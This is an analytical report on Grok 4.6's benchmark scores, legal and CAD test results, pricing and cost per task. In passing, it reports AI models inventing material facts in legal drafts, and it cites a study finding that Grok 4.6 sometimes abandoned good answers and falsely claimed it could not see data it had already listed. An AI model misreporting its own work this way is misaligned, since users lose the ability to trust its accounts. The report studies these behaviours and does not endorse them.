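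The harness may have lowered Sol's score. In August, a run could fail because the record of the job outgrew the context window, or end early because the model stopped without formally submitting its work. Some files also didn't reach the judges because of how the model saved them. Vals AI has since fixed these problems.

A harness can make a large difference on this test. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student paper, reports that a harness designed for legal work raised the share of criteria the same model met from 40% to 69%. Still, the repairs at Vals AI can't be the main explanation, because the low October scores came after them.

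What the checklist leaves out seems more important. It mostly rewards an agent for including everything the lawyers asked for, and an invented fact may cost nothing if no item on the list covers it. In its studies with legal professionals, Harvey found that such inventions were a primary reason for preferring one document over another. Artificial Analysis and Harvey therefore created a version that gives zero to any task with a material hallucination, meaning an invented or contradicted fact that would mislead the reader on an important point. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has results for three models that Vals AI also tested:

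| Model | Tasks completed, Vals AI | Tasks completed, hallucinations penalized | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 |

Grok 4.7's lead over GPT-6 Astra shrinks from 11 points to less than one. The two testers use different harnesses and judges, so the penalty may not account for the whole change. But Grok 4.7 produced about 25 times as many serious inventions as GPT-6 Astra, a difference that is hard to attribute to the setup.

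OpenAI's models seem to write more cautious documents that meet slightly fewer of the criteria. In the Artificial Analysis version, GPT-6.1 Sol met 90.6% of the criteria and Grok 4.7 met 92.8%. With 55 criteria, that difference is only about one more miss per task, but a task fails if the document misses any of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol probably failed in August for the same reason. If so, it and Grok 4.6 were much closer in ability as legal assistants than their scores of 2.5% and 15.8% suggest. Grok 4.6 may also tend to invent facts, as its successor does, but the August score would not show it.

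### How close the tests come to paid work

These tests are much closer to paid work than multiple-choice exams are, because the tasks come from people who do the job and the agent has to produce a file that someone could use. The largest difference from paid work is that the agent gets one attempt and can't ask questions. Artificial Analysis tells it to make reasonable assumptions and write them down. A human analyst would often ask the client what the report is for, send a draft, and revise it after the first meeting.

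AA-Briefcase doesn't test whether an agent can keep a project going, even though its projects span several weeks. Each task is a separate run, and the agent doesn't see its own earlier submissions. For some later tasks, every model gets the same standard versions of the earlier work. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means an agent's mistakes in week one don't carry over into its later work.

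Grok 4.6 scores 1753 on GDPval-AA, where Artificial Analysis sets human performance at 1000. According to the Elo formula, judges should prefer Grok 4.6's work to a professional's about 99% of the time. It's hard to believe that its work is actually better that often. In OpenAI's 2025 study, human experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's on just under half the tasks.

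Models have improved a lot since then, so Grok 4.6 may well beat professionals on most of these tasks. But the 99% figure depends on AI judges and a long chain of comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis concentrates its matches on models with similar ratings, so few would directly test a gap of 753 points. OpenAI's study also attributed part of the leading model's success to polished formatting, which could influence AI judges too.

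The time needed to check the work may matter more to an employer than any of these scores. If Grok 4.6 drafts a legal memo that meets 94% of the requirements, a lawyer still has to find the three or four missing items, and nothing in the memo marks where they should be. That check might take minutes for a routine summary, but for the documents in a company sale, the lawyer might have to read nearly everything the agent read, which would use up much of the time the agent saved.

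## Tests of engineering design and visual work

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 makes stronger first versions of visual and interactive projects than Grok 4.5 usually did, but the company gives no score for website or app design. The nearest measurements are five tests of engineering design, in which models build 3D objects, mechanical parts and circuits. Grok 4.6 beats Grok 4.5 on all four tests that include both models, and it comes first overall in two of the five.

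### The claim about first versions

According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 can work out an application's structure and visual style from a concrete product idea in one pass, and the user can then improve the result through rounds of feedback. SpaceXAI compares the model only with Grok 4.5, so the claim doesn't show whether it makes better websites than rival models.

The announcement offers a demonstration video and the company's description of its own trials as evidence. A demonstration shows that a model can get a good result at least once. Testing whether first versions improved in general would require giving both Grok models the same prompts, keeping the failures, and showing the results to judges who didn't know which model made them. SpaceXAI reports no such comparison. The closest test in its launch table is AA-Briefcase, where part of the grade is for the presentation of office documents.

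Arena, a website that ranks models by its visitors' votes, runs the most suitable independent test. In the web development version, two anonymous models build a site from the same request, and the visitor picks the better one (Epoch AI, *Text Arena (Coding)*). By 19 June, Arena (2026) had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating, 1654.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Grok 4.6 joined this comparison at high effort on the day of its release. The changelog lists new entries but not ratings, so it doesn't show how the model did. It has a matching entry for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, so even a good rating for Grok 4.6 might not settle SpaceXAI's claim. Apart from early users' impressions, the only support for the claim about websites and apps is the company's own statement.

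### Drawing by writing code

Grok 4.6 outputs only text, so it makes visual work by writing code that another program turns into something visible. For a website, it writes the page's text, layout rules and behavior, and a browser draws the result. For a mechanical part, it might write instructions to make a plate 80 mm wide and cut four 5 mm holes in it, which a computer-aided design (CAD) program turns into a solid shape. An engineer can later widen the plate by changing the 80 to 90 and running the code again.

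Grok 4.6 accepts images as input, so an agent can also check how its work looks. The harness sends the model a picture of the page or object, and the model may notice, for example, that a button covers the heading.

Engineering designs are easier to grade than websites because the tester often has a target design to compare them with. The grader checks that the code runs and produces a valid object, then measures how closely the object matches the target. A website made from a broad product idea has no correct version to match, so Arena relies on votes.

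### One 3DCodeBench task, from prompt to score

*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write Python scripts that build objects in Blender 5.0, a 3D modeling program. The objects come from 212 categories. For a bathroom sink, for example, the model gets either a written description or four pictures from different angles. The median reference script is 387 lines long.

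Blender then runs the script. Many first attempts fail here because Blender 5.0 changed some of its commands. A model trained on older examples might try to make a cone with an option called "diameter1", which Blender now rejects. An agent harness returns the error message to the model, which then corrects the name and tries again.

If the script works, Blender produces a mesh, a surface made of many small flat faces. The grader takes pictures of the mesh from the same four angles and uses image-recognition models to measure how similar these are to pictures of the reference sink. It also compares the shapes directly using the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from points on each surface to the nearest point on the other. A perfect copy would score close to zero.

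Gao and colleagues average each quality measure in two ways. The first average covers only the objects Blender could build, and the second also includes the failures, giving each the worst score. If 80% of a model's scripts run and the resulting objects average 0.75 for similarity, the second average is 0.60.

These measures can miss faults that a person would see immediately. Suppose the sink's tap floats 2 cm above the basin. If the tap makes up 5% of the points, the misplaced points raise the average distance by only about 0.1 cm, and the pictures still look much like a sink. Gao and colleagues found that floating and disconnected parts were common, even in objects from the best models they tested.

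Still, the automatic scores rank models much as people do. Gao and colleagues collected about 3,100 votes on pairs of objects from 12 models. The correlation between the resulting ratings and one picture-similarity measure was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Whether the script ran was the weakest predictor of the votes.

### Results on the five tests

SpaceXAI reports these scores in the model card. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 ran at max. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at max on EEBench and CADBench and at xhigh on the other two tests that include it.

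| Test | Who ran it | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, xhigh | Grok 4.5, high | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCodeBench | No outside tester named | 54.0% | — | 49.8% | 49.9% | 43.7% | — |
| CADGenBench | Mecado | 40.9% | — | 33.2% | 36.6% | — | 37.1% |
| CADBench | gNucleus | 87.8% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 90.6% | — | 86.5% |
| PartBench | Normal Factory | — | 58.5% | — | 52.4% | 59.9% | 59.0% |
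| EEBench | Atopile | 53.0% | 60.0% | 50.9% | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% |

**3DCodeBench.** Grok 4.6 scored 54.0%. SpaceXAI calls the score a "reward" for code that runs and shapes that are accurate, but doesn't explain how it combines the two. The score is not the percentage of objects built correctly. The benchmark's paper has no combined score, so its results can't be compared with those in the card.

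Most of the lost points were probably for inaccurate shapes. In the paper, agent harnesses raised the average share of scripts that ran from 72% to 99.5% but did not bring the objects closer to their targets. If Grok Build helped Grok 4.6 in the same way, nearly all of its scripts ran, and its lead over Opus 5 would come from more accurate objects. That would be closer to what SpaceXAI claims about visual work.

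The lead would be more impressive against a wider field. SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.6 only with Grok 4.5 and Claude models, and the Claudes weren't the strongest family in the paper. Human voters rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 highest, 157 points above Claude Opus 4.7, which implies that GPT-5.5 would win about 71% of comparisons between the two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also well ahead of Opus 4.7.

Oddly, Fable 5 scored 47.0%, three points lower than the older Opus 4.8. The harness may have suited it poorly, as with Opus 5 on the MTS eval, though SpaceXAI doesn't say which harness the rivals used. Because the harness may have lowered the rivals' scores, Grok 4.6's improvement over Grok 4.5 is easier to trust than its first place.

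**CADGenBench**, which an outside company ran, shows the largest gain over Grok 4.5, at 7.7 points. In the part SpaceXAI reports, the agent must turn an engineering drawing into a solid model in STEP, a standard CAD file format. The dataset page, *CADGenBench (Inputs)*, lists 49 such tasks, based on real mechanical parts with features such as slots and bolt patterns. The correct solids are private, so a model can't have memorized them from the public dataset.

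The test has 49 parts, so the gain over Grok 4.5 equals full credit on almost four parts, and the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol equals full credit on about two. Models can differ greatly on a single part. *CAD Generation*, a Chinese-language introduction to the subject, lists scores on one drawing of 0.403 for Qwen3.8 Max, 0.243 for Opus 5 and 0.227 for Sol. In SpaceXAI's comparison, which doesn't include Qwen, Grok 4.6 came first among only four models, one of them its predecessor.

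CADGenBench also has 32 editing tasks, for which SpaceXAI gives no scores. In one, the agent has to cut an impeller's blades from seven to five without changing anything else. Engineers often adapt existing parts instead of designing new ones, so this half of the test may matter just as much to them.

In **CADBench**, agents write editable models for FreeCAD, a free design program, from descriptions in ordinary language (hodgesj, *Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks*). Grok 4.6 improved by 4.1 points at high effort, but Opus 5 stayed ahead of it even at xhigh. All the scores are above 80%, which leaves little room for improvement.

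Three benchmarks are called CADBench, and their scores can't be compared. The one in SpaceXAI's card is also called Parametric CAD Bench. In May, *CadBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) introduced an unrelated MIT test in which models must recover CAD programs from images and 3D scans. The third benchmark dates from 2024.

SpaceXAI added **PartBench**, a test of mechanical part design, in the revised card. Grok 4.6 came third of four, 1.4 points behind Fable 5 and about six ahead of Opus 5. Grok 4.5 has no score, so the results don't show whether Grok 4.6 is an improvement.

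### Circuits

EEBench tests how well models design circuits and other electrical hardware. Graders check whether the designs are physically correct and do their job. EEBench's makers said on Hacker News that they had been looking for the best model for their own design agent. They found it hard to define a good circuit because most engineers rely on intuition and long experience, so they tried to turn that judgment into formal checks.

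At high effort, Grok 4.6 scored 2.1 points higher than Grok 4.5, so most of its nine-point lead at xhigh comes from the higher effort setting.

Some of that lead may also be due to chance. A later EEBench result, 69.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the August scores were as uncertain, they couldn't show whether Grok 4.6 was better than Opus 5, Fable 5 or its own predecessor. They would still show that Grok 4.6 at xhigh beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored more than 20 points lower.

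### Training and harness effects

The CAD environments in Grok 4.6's reinforcement learning may resemble these tests. Most of the tests check whether the code runs and how closely the shape matches a target, which is also the obvious way to reward a model automatically in training. The results fit this explanation, since at the same effort level Grok 4.6 gained four to eight points on the three tests of 3D shapes and only two on circuits, which SpaceXAI doesn't list among its training environments. With so few tests and such wide margins of error, the pattern could also be chance.

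Training for CAD is reasonable if customers want CAD, but the model may have learned the style of the test and may improve less on an engineer's own parts. This risk is greatest for 3DCodeBench. Gao and colleagues released almost 13,000 examples with working scripts, from the same 212 categories as the test, and offered them for fine-tuning. Their paper dates from June 2026, the last month covered by Grok 4.6's supplemental training data. Nothing indicates that SpaceXAI used the examples, but the company doesn't report checking for overlap.

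The harness can also change which model ranks first. According to a comment in a Hacker News discussion of gNucleus's CADBench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equal in the shared harness mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.5 pulled ahead only in OpenAI's Codex, while Opus 4.7 did better in mini-swe-agent than in Anthropic's Claude Code. On EEBench, PartBench and CADGenBench, every model ran in its own maker's harness, so small gaps between companies there are weak evidence of differences between the models themselves. On CADBench, all the models seem to have run in Grok Build, which would make Opus 5's first place there more impressive.

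### Shapes that look right and parts that work

A part can match the target shape closely and still be unusable. A bracket with bolt holes 2 mm too close together looks almost identical to the correct one but won't fit the machine. *CAD-bench*, another benchmark with a similar name, includes tasks that test whether a part works. The best model without an agent harness scored 59.9% overall, but most models without one scored close to zero on the functional tasks. Agents did better but still often failed on mechanisms and on the surfaces where parts meet.

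Combining several parts is also harder. In *P3D-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the highest score was 84.7 out of 100 for building an object from a written description, but 68.0 for assemblies. Neither benchmark's published results include Grok 4.6. An engineer who uses it to design a new bracket would still need to measure the holes, and would need to test any design with moving parts before making it.

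## Price and measured cost per task

SpaceXAI kept Grok 4.5's headline price for Grok 4.6. That price is less than half what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5 or OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. The average task still costs more than it did on Grok 4.5, mostly because of the text an agent sends back to the model at every step. Grok 4.6 was clearly cheaper per task than Opus 5 and Sol when it came out, but by September Sol could match Grok 4.6's score for less.

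### The price list

Providers charge separately for input and output. They also give a discount for a cache hit, which is input they have recently processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. These are the prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Fresh input | Cache hits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Grok 4.6, prompts of 200,000 tokens or more | $4.00 | $1.00 | $12.00 |
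| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $0.30 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before 21 August | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |

SpaceXAI's documentation confirms the surcharge for long prompts. It applies to the whole request, including the output, not only to the tokens past the limit. Input costs about 10 cents for a request with 199,000 cached tokens and 20 cents for one with 200,000. Once an agent goes past the limit, every later step costs double unless the harness shortens the record.

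SpaceXAI sells a fast variant at twice the normal price, but its announcement includes no figure for the speedup. The company also doubled the usage included in Cursor and Grok Build plans for the first week, so early users on those plans may have underestimated the model's cost.

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) listed Grok 4.5's price for cache hits as $0.50 on the model's release day in July. The price was $0.30 when Grok 4.6 came out, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5* documentation lists the same figure. SpaceXAI apparently cut the price within five weeks, then charged the original $0.50 for Grok 4.6.

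Grok 4.6's price advantage over Opus 5 disappears for cached input. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic takes 90% off for cache hits on Opus 5, which brings them to $0.50, the same as Grok 4.6. However, Anthropic adds 25% when it first stores text in the cache.

OpenAI cut Sol's price nine days after Grok 4.6 came out and called the cut a promotion lasting until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The price of cached input fell from $0.50 to $0.40, according to a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. Since then, Grok 4.6 has cost 50% less than Sol for fresh input and 70% less for output, but 25% more for cached input.

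LLMBase's *SpaceXAI* page lists Kimi K3 at $4 for input and $18 for output. LLMBase is a reseller that runs models on European servers, so Moonshot AI's own price may be different. AWS charges SpaceXAI's standard rates for Grok 4.6 on Bedrock if it can handle a request anywhere in the world, and 10% more if the customer wants it kept in a particular region.

### The same job at different prices

An agent resends its record at every step, so most of its input is text the provider has already processed. On Grok 4.6, a coding job with 1 million fresh input tokens, 4 million cached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $4.60: $2.00 for the fresh input, $2.00 for the cached input and $0.60 for the output.

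| Model | Fresh input | Cache hits | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $4.60 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $1.20 | $0.60 | $3.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $6.25 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $10.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, old price | $5.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new price | $4.00 | $1.60 | $2.00 | $7.60 |

The Opus 5 figure includes the 25% charge for storing fresh input in the cache. OpenAI also charges for this, but the table leaves it out, so Sol would cost somewhat more than shown.

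Grok 4.6 costs 21% more than Grok 4.5 for identical work, and the whole difference comes from cache hits. If caching failed completely, Grok 4.6's bill would rise to $10.60. This can happen when a company's requests go to different servers, because a server that hasn't processed the conversation has nothing to reuse. SpaceXAI recommends that developers give each conversation a cache key, which sends all its requests to the same server. It warns that without one, they will often pay the full input price.

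Models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job, but the table assumes they don't. If Sol could finish the job with half the tokens, it would cost $3.80 at the new price, 80 cents less than Grok 4.6. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues for this reason that cost per task matters more than cost per token. In June, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) said Claude Sonnet 5 would cost more per task than the larger Claude Opus 4.8. At its highest effort setting, Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns on office work as earlier Anthropic models.

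### Measured cost in August

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of each test in its Intelligence Index from the tokens a model used and the model's list prices. It divides that cost by the number of tasks, then averages the results using each test's weight in the index. The rivals' figures below are from July, just before a small update to the index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the figures for the Claude models and Sol.

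| Model | Cost per index task |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | $0.31 |
| Grok 4.6, high | $0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | $2.03 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | $2.75 |

Grok 4.6 cost 45% less than Sol, which had the same index score, and 59% less than Opus 5, which scored two points higher.

Grok 4.6's average cost per task is 2.7 times that of Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis praised SpaceXAI for improving the model without raising the headline price, but customers still pay more for the average task. The cache price can't explain the increase, since Grok 4.5's rate was also $0.50 when Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $0.31 per task. The small update to the index probably had some effect, but most of the rise must come from Grok 4.6 using more tokens.

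Customers could avoid the increase by choosing low effort, which cost $0.25 per task according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*. But Grok 4.6 scored 52 at that setting, below Grok 4.5. Medium effort was a better compromise, scoring 59, two points below high effort.

### September, at every effort level

In September, Artificial Analysis was using version 4.3 of the index, which has longer and harder tests. Its *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* comparison gives figures for each effort level, and its *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Nex-N2-Pro* comparison covers Grok 4.5 on the same version.

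| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, low | 35 | $0.48 | 10,000 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4.6, medium | 43 | $1.50 | 28,000 | 8.5 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 44 | $1.86 | 36,000 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 44 | $2.32 | 38,000 | 11.3 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 39 | $1.04 | 27,000 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 42 | $0.81 | 13,000 | 4.0 |
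| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 44 | $1.18 | 20,000 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 | 7.5 |

This is the best evidence on cost because all the models were run on the same tests, and it is much less favorable to Grok 4.6 than the August figures. Sol at xhigh matched Grok 4.6's score of 44 at 37% lower cost and in a little over half the time. Sol at max cost 13 cents more than Grok 4.6 at high and scored three points higher.

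OpenAI's price cut explains only part of this. At the old prices, Sol at xhigh would have cost about $1.58 per task, still less than Grok 4.6. The August comparison used Sol at max, its most expensive setting, and on version 4.3 moving from xhigh to max raised its cost by 69%. A customer who didn't need Sol's best work could probably have narrowed the gap in August too by choosing a lower setting.

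Running the whole index cost $2,352 with Grok 4.6 at high and $3,465 with Sol at max. Each model generated roughly 90 million output tokens, which cost about $560 for Grok 4.6 and $1,800 for Sol. The remaining cost, nearly all of it for input, was about $1,790 for Grok 4.6 and $1,670 for Sol. SpaceXAI's low output price therefore saved about $1,240, but its low price for fresh input didn't reduce the total input cost. Grok 4.6 must have used more input tokens, had a higher price for cached ones, or had more prompts above the surcharge limit.

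Artificial Analysis wrote in August that output prices dominate the cost of reasoning-heavy work. That roughly holds for Sol, where output made up half the cost, but output was only a quarter of the cost on Grok 4.6.

### Slower and more expensive than Grok 4.5

At high effort on the September index, Grok 4.6 cost 79% more per task than Grok 4.5 and took 30% longer.

Grok 4.6 used 9,000 more output tokens per task, which accounts for about 5 of the extra 82 cents. The higher cache price could account for at most 59 cents, and only if all of Grok 4.5's input had been cache hits. The remaining cost, at least 18 cents, must come from sending more input or from more prompts long enough to double the price.

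Grok 4.6 takes longer per task because it generates more reasoning tokens, 19,000 compared with 10,000 for Grok 4.5. The rest of its output stayed at about 17,000 tokens, and the two models run at almost the same speed, 59 tokens per second for Grok 4.6 and 58 for Grok 4.5. The wait before the first token of an answer also rose, from about 10 seconds to 41, which someone using the model interactively would notice.

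Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing output tokens by output speed, so they leave out that first wait and the time an agent spends running tools. Leaving out tool time probably doesn't distort the comparison much, because tools took only about 12% of the total time on AA-Briefcase, the firm's test of long office projects (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

SpaceXAI seems to have made both models faster since then. Artificial Analysis now measures Grok 4.6 at 76 tokens per second at high effort, and its *Grok 4.5* lists 73 for the older model. The new figures include the initial wait and the September ones did not, so the real improvement is probably larger than these figures show. Sol's speed had also risen, to 102 tokens per second, in Artificial Analysis' later comparison, *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*.

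A model that costs more per attempt can still be cheaper per finished task if it fails less often, because the cost of a finished task is roughly the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If Grok 4.6 costs 1.8 times as much per attempt as Grok 4.5, it has to succeed more than 1.8 times as often to be cheaper overall. It slightly exceeds that ratio on the very hard command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.5 at 10.6% on that test, and its comparison *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists Grok 4.6 at 21%. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across business apps, the score rose only from 58% to 67%, so Grok 4.5 would be much better value. These comparisons assume the cost ratio is the same on every test, which it surely isn't, but Grok 4.5 should still be the cheaper choice for work it can usually do.

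### Fewer turns on AA-Briefcase

Grok 4.6 looks most efficient on AA-Briefcase, where it took about 53 turns per task, compared with 103 for Opus 5 at max, and used a quarter of the input tokens. The launch article by Artificial Analysis reports an average input per task of about 0.5 billion tokens for Grok 4.6 and 2.0 billion for Opus 5.

The token counts can't be per-task figures. Grok 4.6 accepts at most 500,000 tokens at a time, so 53 turns could use no more than 26.5 million. The cost would also be too high, since 2 billion tokens would cost $1,000 at the cache-hit price, but Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5 at $17.79 per task.

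The figures make sense as totals for the whole benchmark. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, so Grok 4.6 used about 5.5 million input tokens per task and Opus 5 used about 22 million. At the cache-hit price, Opus 5's input tokens cost $11 per task, which leaves a plausible $6.79 of its cost per task for output and for storing new text in the cache.

Grok 4.6's smaller number of turns can explain nearly all of the saving in input. Each turn resends everything before it, so if each adds about the same amount of text, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Grok 4.6 took 51% as many turns as Opus 5, so by this estimate it would use about 26% as much input (0.51² ≈ 0.26). It probably saved input by stopping sooner rather than by reading less at each step.

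On the same assumption, Grok 4.6's prompts would have reached about 200,000 tokens by the end of an average task, which is where the surcharge starts. Longer tasks would exceed that threshold, which could be one reason Grok 4.6's costs rose so much on tests with long jobs.

Artificial Analysis doesn't give a cost for Grok 4.6 in that article, but based on the tokens used, it was probably about $3 to $5 per task, assuming most of the input came from the cache. Fable 5, which had almost the same rating, cost $22.30. Opus 5 is a closer match at high effort than at max. At high effort, it took 76 turns, cost $10.41 and was rated slightly above Grok 4.6. For this kind of work, Grok 4.6 probably cost less than half as much as any Claude model of similar quality.

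### CursorBench and Vals AI

Cursor calculates the cost of its coding tasks in much the same way, by applying each company's list prices to the tokens used. It has also recalculated old results after price changes, so a model's cost on the chart can change without a new test. Cursor's chart for CursorBench 3.2 includes these results:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens | Steps |
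|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% | $1.51 | 19,521 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 66.7% | $3.91 | 27,932 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | $5.69 | 28,320 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | $8.23 | 61,838 | 78 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 70.5% | $17.32 | 103,525 | 72 |

Grok 4.5 matched Opus 5 at high effort for well under half the cost, though leaked Cursor code may have raised Grok's score. Grok 4.6 at high effort scored about the same as Opus 5 at max. If Grok 4.6's cost rose over Grok 4.5's by as much as it did on the two versions of the Intelligence Index, it would be about $2.70 to $4.10 per task, at most half what Opus 5 cost for the same score. Grok 4.6 was therefore very likely good value in Cursor in August.

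Chance affects these costs as well as the scores. Grok 4.5 cost $1.54 per task at medium effort, three cents more than at high effort, even though it wrote slightly less. It took one more step on average at medium effort, and each step requires resending the record.

Vals AI measured Grok 4.6 at $1.61 and 12.6 minutes per test on the Vals Index, also at high effort. Vals AI's *Grok 4.5* page lists $2.46 and 15.7 minutes for the older model, but Vals AI almost certainly changed its tests between the two results. The difference therefore doesn't show that Grok 4.6 is cheaper or faster, and it isn't good evidence against Artificial Analysis's measurements. Grok 4.5's score on that page is 44.72%, 27 points below Grok 4.6's, while the two models were only five points apart on the Intelligence Index in August.

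### From $0.84 to $4.68

Artificial Analysis now lists Grok 4.6 at $4.68 per index task, more than five times the August figure, although SpaceXAI hasn't raised the price. The current figure is for xhigh effort, which cost 25% more than high effort in September. The rest of the increase comes mainly from the longer tests now in the index. One of them, AA-Briefcase, costs $17.79 per task with Opus 5 and has a 15% weight, so it alone would add about $2.70 to that model's average.

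Opus 5's average cost per task rose from $2.03 to $11.82, almost the same factor as Grok 4.6's. Artificial Analysis gives the $11.82 figure for a very slightly earlier version of the index. Opus 5 cost 2.4 times as much as Grok 4.6 in the summer and costs 2.5 times as much now. It takes 24.7 minutes per task, about twice as long as Grok 4.6.

On the current index, Grok 4.6 used 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens, or 57 input tokens for every output token. The output cost about $480, excluding the long-prompt surcharge. If 90% of the input came from the cache, charging Grok 4.5's rate for cache hits would have cut the bill by about $820, more than making the output free would have.

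## Evidence from agent transcripts and early users

SpaceXAI says it "started to see more self-testing and verification" from Grok 4.6 on longer runs, but it published no measurement of this. LatchBio, a San Francisco company that makes software for biologists, analyzed 1,716 runs on short tasks just after the release. It found that Grok 4.6's analysis was better than Grok 4.5's, but that the model also abandoned good answers and sometimes claimed it couldn't see data it had already listed.

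### The self-testing claim

SpaceXAI worded the claim cautiously, but others repeated it less cautiously. Cursor's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!* drops "started to see" and says the model "does more self-testing". An independent blog post, *Grok 4.6 is here*, changes "more" to "better". SpaceXAI was describing an impression from its own trial projects. It didn't say how long the runs were, how often the model tested its work or whether the tests caught anything.

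The model card has no score for self-testing either. Its closest evidence is the inference-speed trial, in which SpaceXAI required an earlier checkpoint to verify every gain. That shows the model can check its work when told to, but the claim is that it does so unprompted.

SpaceXAI could have measured self-testing by giving both Grok models the same long tasks and recording what each one checked before it stopped. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has suitable categories for an agent's strongest final check: a relevant test, an unrelated test, a manual trial of the program, a build with no test, or nothing. It also records whether the checks covered the whole task and whether the agent had any evidence when it dismissed a failed test as unrelated. With labels like these, SpaceXAI could have replaced "more self-testing" with a statement that the share of runs ending in a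 relevant test rose from, say, 40% to 60%.

### What a transcript adds to a score

A transcript can show where a failed run went wrong and whether the agent had a chance to notice.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs on tasks the agent could sometimes solve. The researchers continued each run many times from different points to estimate the agent's chance of success from each. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, or around step 21 of 75. In 40 of the 47 runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the first edit, so the agent usually had a signal it could respond to. These results support checking work during a run, as SpaceXAI describes, because by the end an agent may have built a lot on its mistake.

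Transcripts can also show when an agent passed a test by luck. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes earlier research that found solutions that passed their tests despite a flawed process. It also cites a comparison in which the longer runs were often the ones that failed, so a long transcript isn't a sign of careful work.

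### LatchBio's 1,716 runs

LatchBio isn't among the evaluation partners SpaceXAI thanks in the model card, though SpaceXAI has since cited its results. LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* covers tasks that start partway through an analysis. The agent gets real data files and has to make one well-defined decision, such as how many cells to keep. A program can grade that decision against a fixed answer.

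Short tasks of this kind can still be hard. *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) describes 106 of them from epigenomics, the study of how cells control which genes are active. The best of the 16 combinations of model and harness tested passed 45% of its attempts.

Grok 4.6 was about as accurate as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and LatchBio found no cheaper way to reach that accuracy on these tasks. The model improved most over Grok 4.5 on EpiBench and on TxBench, which covers early drug research. It roughly matched Opus 5 on scBench, a set of single-cell biology tasks, and on a test of biosecurity monitoring. It did worse than Grok 4.5 only on SpatialBench, where agents analyze gene activity across a piece of tissue.

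In a later post, SpaceXAI named SpatialBench as a test where Grok matches or beats other leading models. That could be true despite the drop in score if Grok 4.5 was already strong on it. The company may also have meant a newer version of Grok 4.6, since LatchBio later tested an updated checkpoint that behaved differently on refusals. The faults LatchBio found in August may therefore be less common in the version SpaceXAI served later.

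Grok 4.6's median amount of reasoning was five to eight times higher than Grok 4.5's on every benchmark. Reasoning only about doubled on Artificial Analysis's September index, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the tasks or settings.

On TxBench, both Grok models took a median of 14 turns and made 14 tool calls. Grok 4.6 thought longer before each action but didn't take more actions, so it can't have run many extra tests there. Across the study, it used the dedicated tools for reading and writing files about three times as much, often to save intermediate results and read them back.

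### Where the extra reasoning helped

The clearest improvement came on a spatial task with tissue samples from eight donors. The instrument measures gene activity at thousands of points in the tissue and gives each point a barcode. The agent had to decide which genes showed a statistically significant difference.

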